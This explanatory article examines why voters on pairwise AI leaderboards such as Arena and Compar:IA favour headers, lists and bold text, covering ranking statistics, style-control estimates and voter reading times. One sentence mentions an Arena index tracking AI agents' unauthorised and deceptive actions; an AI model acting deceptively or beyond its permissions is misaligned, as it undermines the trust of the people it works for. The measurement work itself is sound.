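# How crowd voters on pairwise AI leaderboards come to favour headers, lists and bold text

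## What does a voter on a pairwise arena see and do?

A pairwise arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI language models side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The site's operators use the votes to rank the models. The best-known site, Arena, began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. The French government runs a similar one, Compar:IA, where the voters are volunteers. On these sites, answers with more headers, lists and bold text tend to win more votes. The reason is less clear, and any explanation has to fit what voters see and what the site asks them to do.

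Arena has had three names, and the research literature uses all of them. It opened as Chatbot Arena under LMSYS, a research group. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, and LMSYS wrote in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that it was time for the project to "graduate and stand on its own". The team formed a company called LMArena in spring 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026, explaining that the site had outgrown the "LM", for language model. The company makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

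The founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gave two reasons in *Chatbot Arena* for asking a crowd. Ordinary benchmarks use fixed questions, which can leak into models' training data, and many everyday tasks have no agreed right answer to score against. They also thought it would be difficult to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale consistently, so they asked people only which of two answers was better.

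### One battle

The site supplies no questions, so the visitor types a prompt, on any subject and in any language. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". A visitor who cannot decide can keep writing to the same two models before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four buttons offered during the study period: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

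Voters don't have to give a reason for their choice or follow a rubric. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to "dig into the responses" and pick whichever best fits their needs. In a June 2025 introduction, LMArena told newcomers, "You decide. Everyone votes differently". Someone who checks every fact and someone who picks the answer that looks better have both followed the instructions.

Voters have fairly little to read, at least in the early data. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, the average answer was 269 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 200 English words, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. A typical voter therefore had about 400 words to compare. LMArena still classed fewer than 18% of recent prompts as multi-turn in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which it published with 140,000 conversations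 held between April and July 2025.

What those words look like depends on a step that most visitors never notice. A language model cannot draw a header or a bullet point. It writes plain text with marks in it, in a notation called markdown, and the web page converts the marks into visible formatting. Take an invented case, in which a visitor asks how to keep cut basil fresh. One model might return these characters:

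```
### Keeping basil fresh

Treat it **like cut flowers**:

- Trim the stems.
- Stand them in a glass of water.
- Keep the glass **out of the fridge**.
```

The page displays them like this:

> ### Keeping basil fresh
>
> Treat it **like cut flowers**:
>
> - Trim the stems.
> - Stand them in a glass of water.
> - Keep the glass **out of the fridge**.

The other model might return a single unformatted sentence: treat basil like cut flowers, trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water and keep the glass out of the fridge. The advice is almost word for word the same, so a voter who prefers the first version can only be preferring its layout, which has a title, three separate steps and two phrases that stand out before anyone starts reading.

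In real battles, two models usually differ in both what they say and how they format it, and the better model may also use more lists. LMSYS (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and style by counting the headers, bold passages, list items and length of each answer, then adding the differences between the two answers to its statistical model. It called this correction style control.

Not every battle produces a winner. Chen and colleagues used the site's public vote log from between May 2023 and August 2024, which covers 1,795,852 blind battles. Voters called 18.7% of them a tie and judged both answers bad in another 17.0%, so they picked a winner in a little under two thirds.

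Voters also became more likely to click "both are bad" over time. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The increase remained after controlling for the kind of prompt and changes to the interface, and it also appeared when they compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. Yet among voters who picked a side, the stronger model won just as often at the end of 2024 as at the beginning. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to study preferences in these data, since the choice between A and B seems steadier than the judgment that an answer is good enough.

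### Who votes, and why

Voters receive no pay but get free use of models that would otherwise cost money or require several accounts. Chiang and colleagues expected the free service and the freedom to ask anything to keep people coming. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile of the company for investors, describes the arrangement as a trade of free model use for human evaluations. If that is right, many visitors come with a question they want answered, and voting is incidental. Arena describes its public as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, though this description is not a count of its users.

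The log better shows how the votes are spread between a great many people who vote a few times and a small core of regulars who account for a substantial share of the total. It contains 491,867 voter identifiers, with an average of fewer than four battles each. On pairs of unchanged models, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. Those four or five thousand identifiers averaged somewhere between 55 and 70 votes each, while the rest averaged about two and a half.

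LMSYS derived each identifier from the network address that the vote came from, so the figures count addresses rather than people. A university or an office may put hundreds of people behind one address, and one person may vote from home, from work and from a phone. The true concentration of votes among people could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

The site has grown much larger since that log closed. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The vote total covers the whole platform, which also ranks image generators, video generators and coding tools. The text chat leaderboard had only 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

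By April 2025, the site had served tens of millions of pairings and collected a little over 3 million votes, according to the company's posts as listed by Arena (2026). On those figures, the large majority of comparisons ended without a vote. The ranking reflects the visitors who voted, and they may read or judge responses differently from those who left without voting.

### From votes to a ranking

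Arena needs one score per model from millions of separate A-or-B choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that assigns each model a strength and predicts the outcome of a battle from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength $\xi_A$ and model B has strength $\xi_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

If two models have equal strengths, each has a predicted probability of one half of beating the other. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every strength changes none of them. Arena therefore fixes the level of the scale by assigning one reference model a set score.

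The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so that the order of the games affects the result. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post of that December, the team replaced it with Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes together. The published scores kept the chess scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

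Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the published scores. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the text leaderboard with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.6 was thirteenth with 1,496. Dividing the 31-point gap by 400 gives 0.0775, and raising 10 to that power gives odds of about 1.195 to 1, or a probability of 54.4%. In a hundred battles with decisive votes, the leader would be expected to win 54 if the two models' answers were alike in whatever else the regression adjusts for. Against the second-placed model, seven points behind, it would be expected to win 51.

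Twelve places in the table span less than five percentage points of winning probability, so a layout habit that shifted even a few votes in a hundred could move a model many places up or down. Since November 2025, under Arena's *ranking method*, each model has had a "rank spread", the best and worst places compatible with the confidence intervals. But these intervals account only for random variation in a finite number of votes. If most voters favour bold text, collecting more votes narrows the intervals without reducing that bias.

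The regression also has no data on voters' motives, so it counts a vote for the correct answer and a vote for the tidier one as the same win. Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated battles on models of similar strength, where an extra vote is most informative. As a result, voters often choose between two answers of similar quality, and layout is probably most likely to affect their decision in these cases.

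### What has changed since 2025

For the site's first two years, each vote ended the conversation. Since a new interface launched on 27 May 2025, people can continue after voting. The site shows the models' names, then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side. In the data that LMArena released that summer, about 70% of votes were the first of their session. The longest session had 118 votes.

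LMArena found that after the first vote in a session, Google's Gemini models won less often and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The Gemini models did better in these later rounds when the answer carried over from earlier came from another Gemini model. The answer a voter prefers in one round therefore becomes part of the next, quite possibly along with its headers and bullet points, which matters to anyone who counts votes as independent judgments.

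A second change brought in voters who had not come to compare models. Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. Partway through a conversation, the user gets two answers and picks one or skips. The user then returns to the original chat, as Arena (2026) explains in its help pages. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left, whichever model wrote it, and models from the same developer as the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

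Arena also no longer ranks by votes alone. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. It scores them on signals from users' behaviour and the agents' own work: whether people download the files, express disapproval or have to repeat a correction. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking from July that takes factual accuracy into account and an index from October of agents' unauthorised and deceptive actions. It also lists AutoEvals, which replaces the voter with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. Arena built it from millions of past votes, so its scores may well reflect voters' taste in formatting.

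## How strongly do headers, lists and bold text go with winning a vote?

Win counts for heavily formatted answers are weak evidence of the formatting's effect, because models that format heavily also tend to be stronger. Most published estimates therefore come from style control.

### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds a sum to the gap between the two models' strengths in the Bradley–Terry regression:

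$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each $f$ is a feature, such as length or the number of bold passages. The quantity $z_f$ measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on that feature, and $\gamma_f$ is the style coefficient. The fit estimates the strengths and coefficients together.

Analysts can estimate a coefficient for bold text separately from a model's strength because the same model uses more bold text in some answers than in others. Suppose models A and B meet a thousand times. In half of those battles A uses far more bold text than B, and in the other half they use about the same amount. If A wins more often when it uses more, the coefficient for bold text is positive. Style control then applies that coefficient to every battle, so a model that habitually uses more bold text than its opponents loses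 some of its score.

The counts need a common scale before they go into the regression, because fifty extra tokens and fifty extra headers are very different things. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced style control to the leaderboard, uses the relative difference between the two answers:

$$z_f = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Normalising makes one unit equal to one standard deviation across all battles. The division scales each difference to the size of the values being compared. With length, for example, a gap of 20 tokens is negligible between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it makes an answer of 40 tokens twice as long as one of 20. The relative difference is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

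In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French arena Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) standardised the raw difference $f_A - f_B$. For bold text, the raw and relative differences can differ greatly. If one response has no bold phrases, the relative difference is 1, the largest possible value, whether the other has one or thirty. The raw difference is thirty times larger in the second case.

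So "one standard deviation more bold text" describes different pairs of answers in the two studies, and converting one coefficient into the other would require the original battle data. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their numbers are not comparable with Arena's. The studies may also treat ties differently. The French study drops them, whereas Arena's ordinary rating code counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*. Counting ties that way pulls estimates towards zero.

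### From a coefficient to a winning chance

A style coefficient is a change in log-odds, so $e^{\gamma}$ gives the number by which to multiply the odds of winning. The main Compar:IA estimate for bold text multiplies them by 1.19, an increase of 19%. In an even contest the odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.19 to 1, and the chance of winning is

$$\frac{1.19}{1 + 1.19} \approx 54.3\%$$

When two models are evenly matched, a 19% rise in the odds increases the chance of winning by about four percentage points. The increase is smaller when one model is the clear favourite; a 70% chance, for example, would rise to 73.5%. On the chess rating scale, a 19% rise in the odds adds about 30 points, roughly the gap between first and thirteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard. A model would need that much extra bold text in every battle to gain all 30 points.

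The percentages for Arena below treat its style coefficients as natural logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.249 means 28% higher odds. LMSYS's equation supports this reading because it puts the style term directly inside the ordinary logistic function, with no factor for base ten. Clayton describes the fitting of the ordinary ratings in the same natural-exponential form. However, Arena's published scores use powers of ten. If the code behind the published table also used base ten for style, these percentages would be too low, and 0.249 would mean 77% higher odds.

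### Arena's first measurement

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked alongside much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. The team fitted the regression three ways.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
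| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Headers, lists and bold text go with winning a vote much less strongly than length does. With all four features included in the analysis, an advantage of one standard deviation in length goes with 28% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 56%. The same advantage in lists goes with 3.1% higher odds, in headers with 2.4% and in bold text with 1.9%. The 1.9% increase in odds would raise an even chance to 50.5%. LMSYS called the formatting effects "second order".

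When length is left out, the formatting figures are much larger, at about 12% for lists, 6% for bold and 4.5% for headers. Leaving out formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. Answers with many lists tend to be long, and length also predicted most of what lists predicted on their own. The second row of the table could therefore be quoted as evidence that voters love formatting, and the first as evidence that they barely notice it.

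Small coefficients still moved models a long way.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had been tied for sixth place, so a small change was enough to separate them. On the site's harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

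Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it only two, even though the coefficient for length is much larger. A model's shift depends on both the coefficient and how much the length or formatting of its answers differs from its opponents'. Opus presumably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with unusually little markdown.

These changes are fairly weak evidence that the correction works, because they moved Claude and GPT-4o-mini in the direction that many users already expected.

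### Emoji, tone and the 2025 data

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to Arena's regression. They had noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally. They used a Gemini model to sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

Headers had a coefficient of 0.0290, lists 0.0201 and bold text 0.0135. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381. A very positive tone had about the same coefficient as headers, at 0.0285, while a negative tone had −0.0428, larger in size than any of the formatting coefficients. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero, at −0.0039. After controlling for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

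The same post also gives raw win rates by tone, which suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, so part of the gap may arise because stronger models also tend to write in a more positive tone. The same problem applies to raw win rates by formatting.

These coefficients are close to those of August 2024, although lists and headers have swapped ranks. LMArena also described its style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time when it released its 2025 conversations. Both findings make it less likely that the 2024 result was peculiar to the models being compared that summer.

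Liu (2026) independently analysed that 2025 release to test how well a program could pick the winner without reading the answers. The program was given eleven surface features, including word count, headers, bold text, bullet points and a score for flattery, but not which model wrote each answer. Given one randomly chosen win and one randomly chosen loss, it rated the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the best predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient, and flattery had no detectable association with winning.

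Liu then looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, and overall win rates only 53%, so Liu concluded that formatting decides which of two evenly matched models wins. That seems too strong, because win rates were bound to predict little among pairs chosen for having similar ones, and 58.5% leaves most of the result unexplained. Two models of equal overall strength can also differ in quality on a given prompt, and the better answer may be the longer or tidier one.

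### The Compar:IA study

The most detailed measurement comes from Zilinskas, who works at the French arena Compar:IA, and two colleagues from Université Paris Dauphine. They used the arena's July 2026 data release. They kept French-language conversations that ended in a decisive vote, took one vote from each conversation, and left out models with fewer than 100 battles. The main analysis covers 137,113 battles between 116 models.

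In about 11% of the conversations, people kept chatting after they had voted, so the researchers reconstructed the text that was on the page at the moment of the vote and measured only that. They counted markdown marks with simple search patterns, such as a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase for bold.

They then estimated each of five formatting features alone, all five together, and all five with length and several measures of language. Every version in the table below also includes a term for each model.

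| Feature | Alone | With the other four | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Each figure is the change in the odds of winning for an answer that has one standard deviation more of the feature than the other answer. The figures pool all subjects and tasks, as well as single-turn battles and longer conversations. Bold text is less strongly associated with winning in the longer conversations.

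Bold is the strongest formatting feature in every column. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16.0% to 22.4% in the second column and from 8.8% to 13.6% in the third. The estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero by the third column, although lists look important when considered alone. Headers also lose more than half of their association once the other formatting features enter the regression.

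The last column uses only 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a usable measure of readability or vocabulary. It also caps extreme differences so that a few unusual battles cannot dominate the result. The fair comparison for bold's +11.0% in that column is +20.4%, the figure from the same battles with only formatting in the regression. Nearly half of bold's association therefore overlaps with length and language.

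Length has a coefficient of +8.3% in the full regression, smaller than bold's. In Arena's analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient. Length also had the largest coefficient in Zilinskas and colleagues' data when they added only length to the formatting features, which is the version closest to Arena's. It shrank once they added language measures that overlap with length, such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls almost automatically as an answer gets longer. The effect of length may differ less between the two arenas than their headline figures suggest.

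Word variety, which readers cannot see at a glance, has the largest positive association with winning in the full regression. One standard deviation more variety goes with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The researchers measured variety within a moving window of 50 words, which makes the measure nearly independent of length. They do not call it richness of vocabulary, because names and technical terms also raise the measure, but the association remained when they removed capitalised words as a rough test.

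#### Do the features work in combination?

The researchers found no clear evidence that one formatting feature changes the effect of another, for example that bold text matters more in an answer with headers. They added all ten products of pairs of formatting features to the regression, and none remained significant after they corrected for testing ten at once. The estimate for the product of bold and headers was −3.8%, with an interval from −9.6% to +1.1%.

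The test found no sign that voters reward any combination of formatting beyond the separate effects of its parts, but this is weak evidence that no such combination exists. Most answers contain no code blocks, for instance, so few battles can show how code blocks and headers work together.

#### How much belongs to the models?

After allowing for length, language and the other formatting features, bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning. Adding terms for individual models lowers that figure to 11.0%. It also lowers the figure for vocabulary variety from 32.3% to 16.8%, and the figure for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%.

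More than half of the raw association between bold text and winning disappears once the regression accounts for which model wrote each answer, because popular models format more. Across the 116 models, average use of bold, lists and headers has a correlation of 0.60 with the raw rating. Checking only whether the winning answer had more bold text therefore partly measures which model wrote it.

In these data, the association between bold text and winning is more than twice as large as the effect of bold text on votes. The commonly repeated claim that winners use more bold text is true, but it tends to exaggerate that effect because readers naturally take it to mean that bold text wins votes.

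#### What happens to the ranking?

Adjusting for formatting alone leaves the French ranking broadly intact. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings correlate at 0.985 and imply different favourites in only 5.3% of battles. Even so, Mistral Large 2512 falls from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. Also adjusting for length and language moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more.

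Compar:IA applies its own style control to the public leaderboard by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. These ranks aren't comparable with the study's results because they come from different votes and a different adjustment, but they show how much a model's rank can depend on a setting that casual visitors may never change.

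Two further checks supported the main estimates. The first excluded the battles between models that users had chosen themselves, about a fifth of the total. The remaining randomly drawn pairs gave +20.2% for bold with formatting alone and +12.4% in the full version. The second check resampled the data by week, which made little difference. But the release has no voter identifiers, so the researchers could not account for one person casting many votes. If a few people with strong tastes vote a lot, the published intervals understate the uncertainty.

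### Asking people in the middle of a chat

Most visitors to Arena and Compar:IA know they are there to compare models, so their taste for formatting could be particular to people who enjoy judging chatbots. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a technical report on a rival leaderboard, offers some evidence from a more ordinary setting.

Scale AI, a company that sells data for training models, runs a chat application in which registered users talk to models of their choice. The application occasionally invites them to compare two answers to the message they have just sent, one from the model they were already using and one from another model. It hides the models' names until the user has voted, then continues the chat from the winning answer. Users can decline to compare, but only before they see either answer, so they cannot skip comparisons that look difficult or dull.

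These voters are unpaid and get free access to expensive models, as a Scale AI product manager told Bloomberg in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). About 60% of them took part in three battles or fewer, so most are not regular judges of chatbots. They also don't represent the general population, since 89% have a college education.

Scale AI's regression includes the differences between two answers in number of tokens, number of markdown elements and loading time. It also accounts for whether an answer came from the model already in use, in case people favour the style they are used to. Longer answers, more formatting and, surprisingly, longer waits were all associated with winning. The company published no numerical coefficients, so readers can't compare its estimate for formatting with the others.

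It did publish raw win rates for length. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A difference of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, far more than in a typical battle, and the rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and the company did not reformat it. Both models ranked low. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th, while o4-mini gained points but no places. When the regression also controlled for length and loading time, o3 was 9th again.

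Slower answers tended to win in Scale AI's original data. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but allows that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. In a later test, it found that GPT-5 ranked lower the more reasoning effort it used, and more reasoning usually means a longer wait. That would be strange if people liked waiting, so it seems more likely that slow answers won for some other reason in the original data. A positive coefficient for bold text could likewise reflect something other than a preference for bold text.

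### Why nobody can separate bold from lists

Many answers that use headers also use lists, and the list items often open with a bold phrase. Imagine an extreme case in which the difference in bold text and the difference in lists are the same number $z$ in every battle. The style part of the regression is then

$$\gamma_{\text{bold}}\, z + \gamma_{\text{lists}}\, z = (\gamma_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_{\text{lists}})\, z$$

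If the measures of bold text and lists always matched, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the predictions. Coefficients of 0.2 and 0 would fit the votes exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2, and collecting another million such votes would not help separate them. The measures don't match perfectly in real answers, but any separate estimate has to come from the battles where they differ. Those battles may be unusual in other ways. For example, an answer with a lot of bold text and no lists could be an essay with key terms highlighted, which is a different kind of answer to a different kind of request.

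An estimate for one feature alone therefore includes part of the association between winning and the features that tend to appear with it. If an answer is one standard deviation ahead on all five Compar:IA formatting features, multiplying the estimates from the "alone" column gives it 107% higher odds of winning, because this counts the overlap between features several times. The joint regression gives 44% higher odds, or a 59% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. When the two answers are also equal in length and language, the odds are about 28% higher, or a 56% chance.

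These combined figures are more reliable than the individual ones, because the data allow a much more precise estimate of the total than of each feature's share. They also fit the question better, since voters hardly ever see two answers that differ only in bold text.

The division of the effect among headers, lists and bold text looks least reliable for lists. Lists have the largest formatting coefficient in Arena's 2024 data and nearly the smallest in the full French regression, and Liu found a slightly negative one for bullet points. In the French study, lists went with winning among low-rated models (+13.8%) and with losing among the highest-rated (−5.4%). These results vary too much for any one of them to justify advising a developer to add bullet points.

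### Why none of these figures is causal

In a hypothetical case, someone asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. One model declines in a single unformatted sentence, and the other gives the limits under two headers, with the doses in bold. The voter chooses the second response because it contains the answer, but in the regression that vote still raises the estimates for headers and bold text.

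Including a term for each model does not solve this, because the terms remove only differences that stay constant from battle to battle, and the same model may refuse one question and answer the next. LMSYS gives another example, in which a model that writes out its reasoning step by step produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get the problem right. In both cases, something about the quality of the answer leads to both the formatting and the vote.

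Adding more controls can also remove too much. A longer answer may be more complete, so holding length fixed may remove some of the quality that voters were right to reward. If using a list leads a model to write more items, part of the list's effect will be attributed to length. The fall in the figure for bold from 20.4% to 11.0% may correct an overestimate or leave out part of a real effect.

Comparing the rankings with benchmarks that have right answers indirectly tests whether style control removes bias or quality. If formatting were only a distraction, adjusting for it should bring the rankings closer to those benchmarks. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven such benchmarks, and the adjustment slightly weakened the agreement with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Every confidence interval included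 zero, and each comparison covered between 10 and 38 models. The Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, which moved so far on the public leaderboard.

This is weak evidence against the assumption that a style-controlled ranking must be more accurate. Good models may well use formatting where it helps, and voters may be right to prefer the formatted answers.

An experiment could measure the effect of formatting better by randomly showing people the same words with or without it. LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas run such a trial.

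## How long do voters spend, and how much do they read?

If voters hardly read the answers, that would help explain why headers and bold text do well, since layout is visible at a glance. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models, wrote in an undated post attacking Arena's leaderboard that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite."

The post contains no timing data. Its main evidence is an audit of 500 votes, in which Surge AI disagreed with 52%, but the audit didn't measure how long voters took. The two seconds may be a figure of speech, but readers can easily take it for a measurement, and Surge AI later treats it as a fact when arguing that voters cannot check what they read. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer paid evaluators to anonymous volunteers.

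### How long does reading take?

Some researchers have timed people they recruited to compare texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, seven undergraduates each received $100 to compare 60 pairs of short stories averaging about 530 words per story. For each pair, they answered six questions, including which story was more engaging and which they preferred overall. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest student to 418 seconds for the slowest.

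The fastest student was an English major who also worked as a professional reader. The researchers kept this student's answers because the pace was steady and because removing them changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points. The second reason is weak because the seven students together preferred one group of models 55% of the time, so removing someone who had clicked at random would also have changed that figure by only about one point. Even with paid readers and logged times, it is hard to tell fast reading from skimming.

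Taking time did not make the students agree, either. Two students chose the same story overall only 52% of the time, about what you would expect by chance. At least on matters of taste, disagreement is poor evidence that someone hasn't read the texts.

The slowest students worked through about 150 words a minute and the fastest about 590, including the time spent on the six questions. The table below uses those two speeds and an assumed 240 words a minute for an ordinary adult reading silently. It applies them to two answers from Arena's early data, about 400 words in total, and to two from Compar:IA.

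The Compar:IA length comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of response times. Its figures imply that a typical first answer had about 1,750 characters. If a French word averages six characters, including the space, that is about 290 words per answer and 580 for the pair.

| Words per minute | Words read in two seconds | Two Arena answers | Two Compar:IA answers |
|---|---|---|---|
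| 150 | 5 | 2 min 40 s | 3 min 52 s |
| 240 | 8 | 1 min 40 s | 2 min 25 s |
| 590 | 20 | 41 s | 59 s |

At 240 words a minute, a voter could read the title and first line of the formatted basil answer shown earlier in two seconds, and none of the other model's answer. Even at the fastest pace, a voter would read at most 5% of the two Arena answers.

Voters don't always need to read everything to vote sensibly, though. If someone asks for the capital of France and one model gets it wrong, the voter can decide from a single word. Voters can also quickly judge an answer in the wrong language or a refusal to help. A vote much quicker than the times in the table may therefore be a good one.

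Surge AI also doesn't specify when its two seconds begin. On Compar:IA, answers appear as the models write them, so people can start reading before the answers are complete. Chen and colleagues looked at 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026 and found that the median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower answer to finish.

Someone who watched the answers appear and voted two seconds after they were complete would have had up to 28 seconds to read, minus the wait for the first words. At 240 words a minute, that is enough for about 110 words, or a fifth of the two answers combined. A typical Compar:IA voter is therefore unlikely to have read for only two seconds, unless they were looking elsewhere while the models wrote. But the time the models took to write is also far too short for most people to read both answers in full.

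Visitors don't seem to be in a rush, judging by what they do after waiting for an answer. Chen and colleagues sorted conversations by how slowly the answers arrived for their length. Among the fastest 80%, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of people who asked a second question barely changed. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, that share was 3.6 percentage points lower. Some people may have spent the wait in another browser tab, though.

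### Arenas that check the time

At least two smaller arenas reject votes cast too quickly. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train language models, then asked people to compare the models in blind battles during two rounds of voting in October 2026. A vote counted only if the voter had had time to read both answers. If most of a browser's votes failed this check, the researchers discarded every vote from that browser.

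In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes in ordinary battles (77%) passed the checks. In the second, 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) passed. The researchers also removed votes they considered noisy, so at most 23% of these votes in the first round and 9% in the second failed the time check.

If the required time was close to a real reading time, most of these voters took far longer than two seconds. Huang and colleagues don't give the threshold in seconds or the reading speed they assumed, so we can't judge how strict the check was. The check also shows only that voters had time to read, since someone who looked at a phone for a minute and then clicked would pass.

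The arena included a second test, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. Voters passed it 100 of 102 times in the first round and 161 of 167 times in the second. They were evidently not clicking at random, though a voter can spot an off-topic answer at a glance.

These voters may also differ from Arena's usual public. The first round took place online and at COLM, a research conference on language models, in San Francisco. Attendees probably find comparing models more interesting than most people do, and they may have felt some social pressure to do it properly. But visitors could draw a ready-made question instead of typing their own, and people who don't need an answer have less reason to read it. The conference round had the lower pass rate, so expertise evidently didn't guarantee a passing vote.

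If the preference for formatting came only from people who voted before they could have read the answers, it should disappear among the votes that passed. Huang and colleagues estimated style coefficients from those votes, leaving out battles in which the models could search the web. They used the same kind of relative difference between answers as Arena. The table converts their coefficients into the change in the odds of winning for an advantage of one standard deviation.

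| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) | Arena, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +18% (−4% to +45%) | +48% (+27% to +75%) | +28% |
| Lists | +34% (+13% to +62%) | +25% (+7% to +44%) | +3% |
| Headers | −1% (−17% to +19%) | +12% (−2% to +29%) | +2% |
| Bold | +25% (+3% to +56%) | −1% (−15% to +18%) | +2% |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. Lists are associated with winning in both rounds. Bold text has nearly as strong an association as lists in the first round but essentially none in the second. The estimates for headers are compatible with zero in both rounds. The differences between lists, headers and bold text deserve little weight because there are so few votes and these features tend to appear together.

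The estimates for lists are much larger than Arena's, but they don't show that slower voters like lists more, because the models here were small and uneven. In the first round, one model's answers had a median length of only 61 tokens. Against answers that short, an answer with a list may win simply because it is complete.

So some preference for formatted answers remains among people who had time to read, which counts against haste as the whole explanation. Haste could still make the preference stronger, but checking this would also require the coefficients for the rejected votes, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

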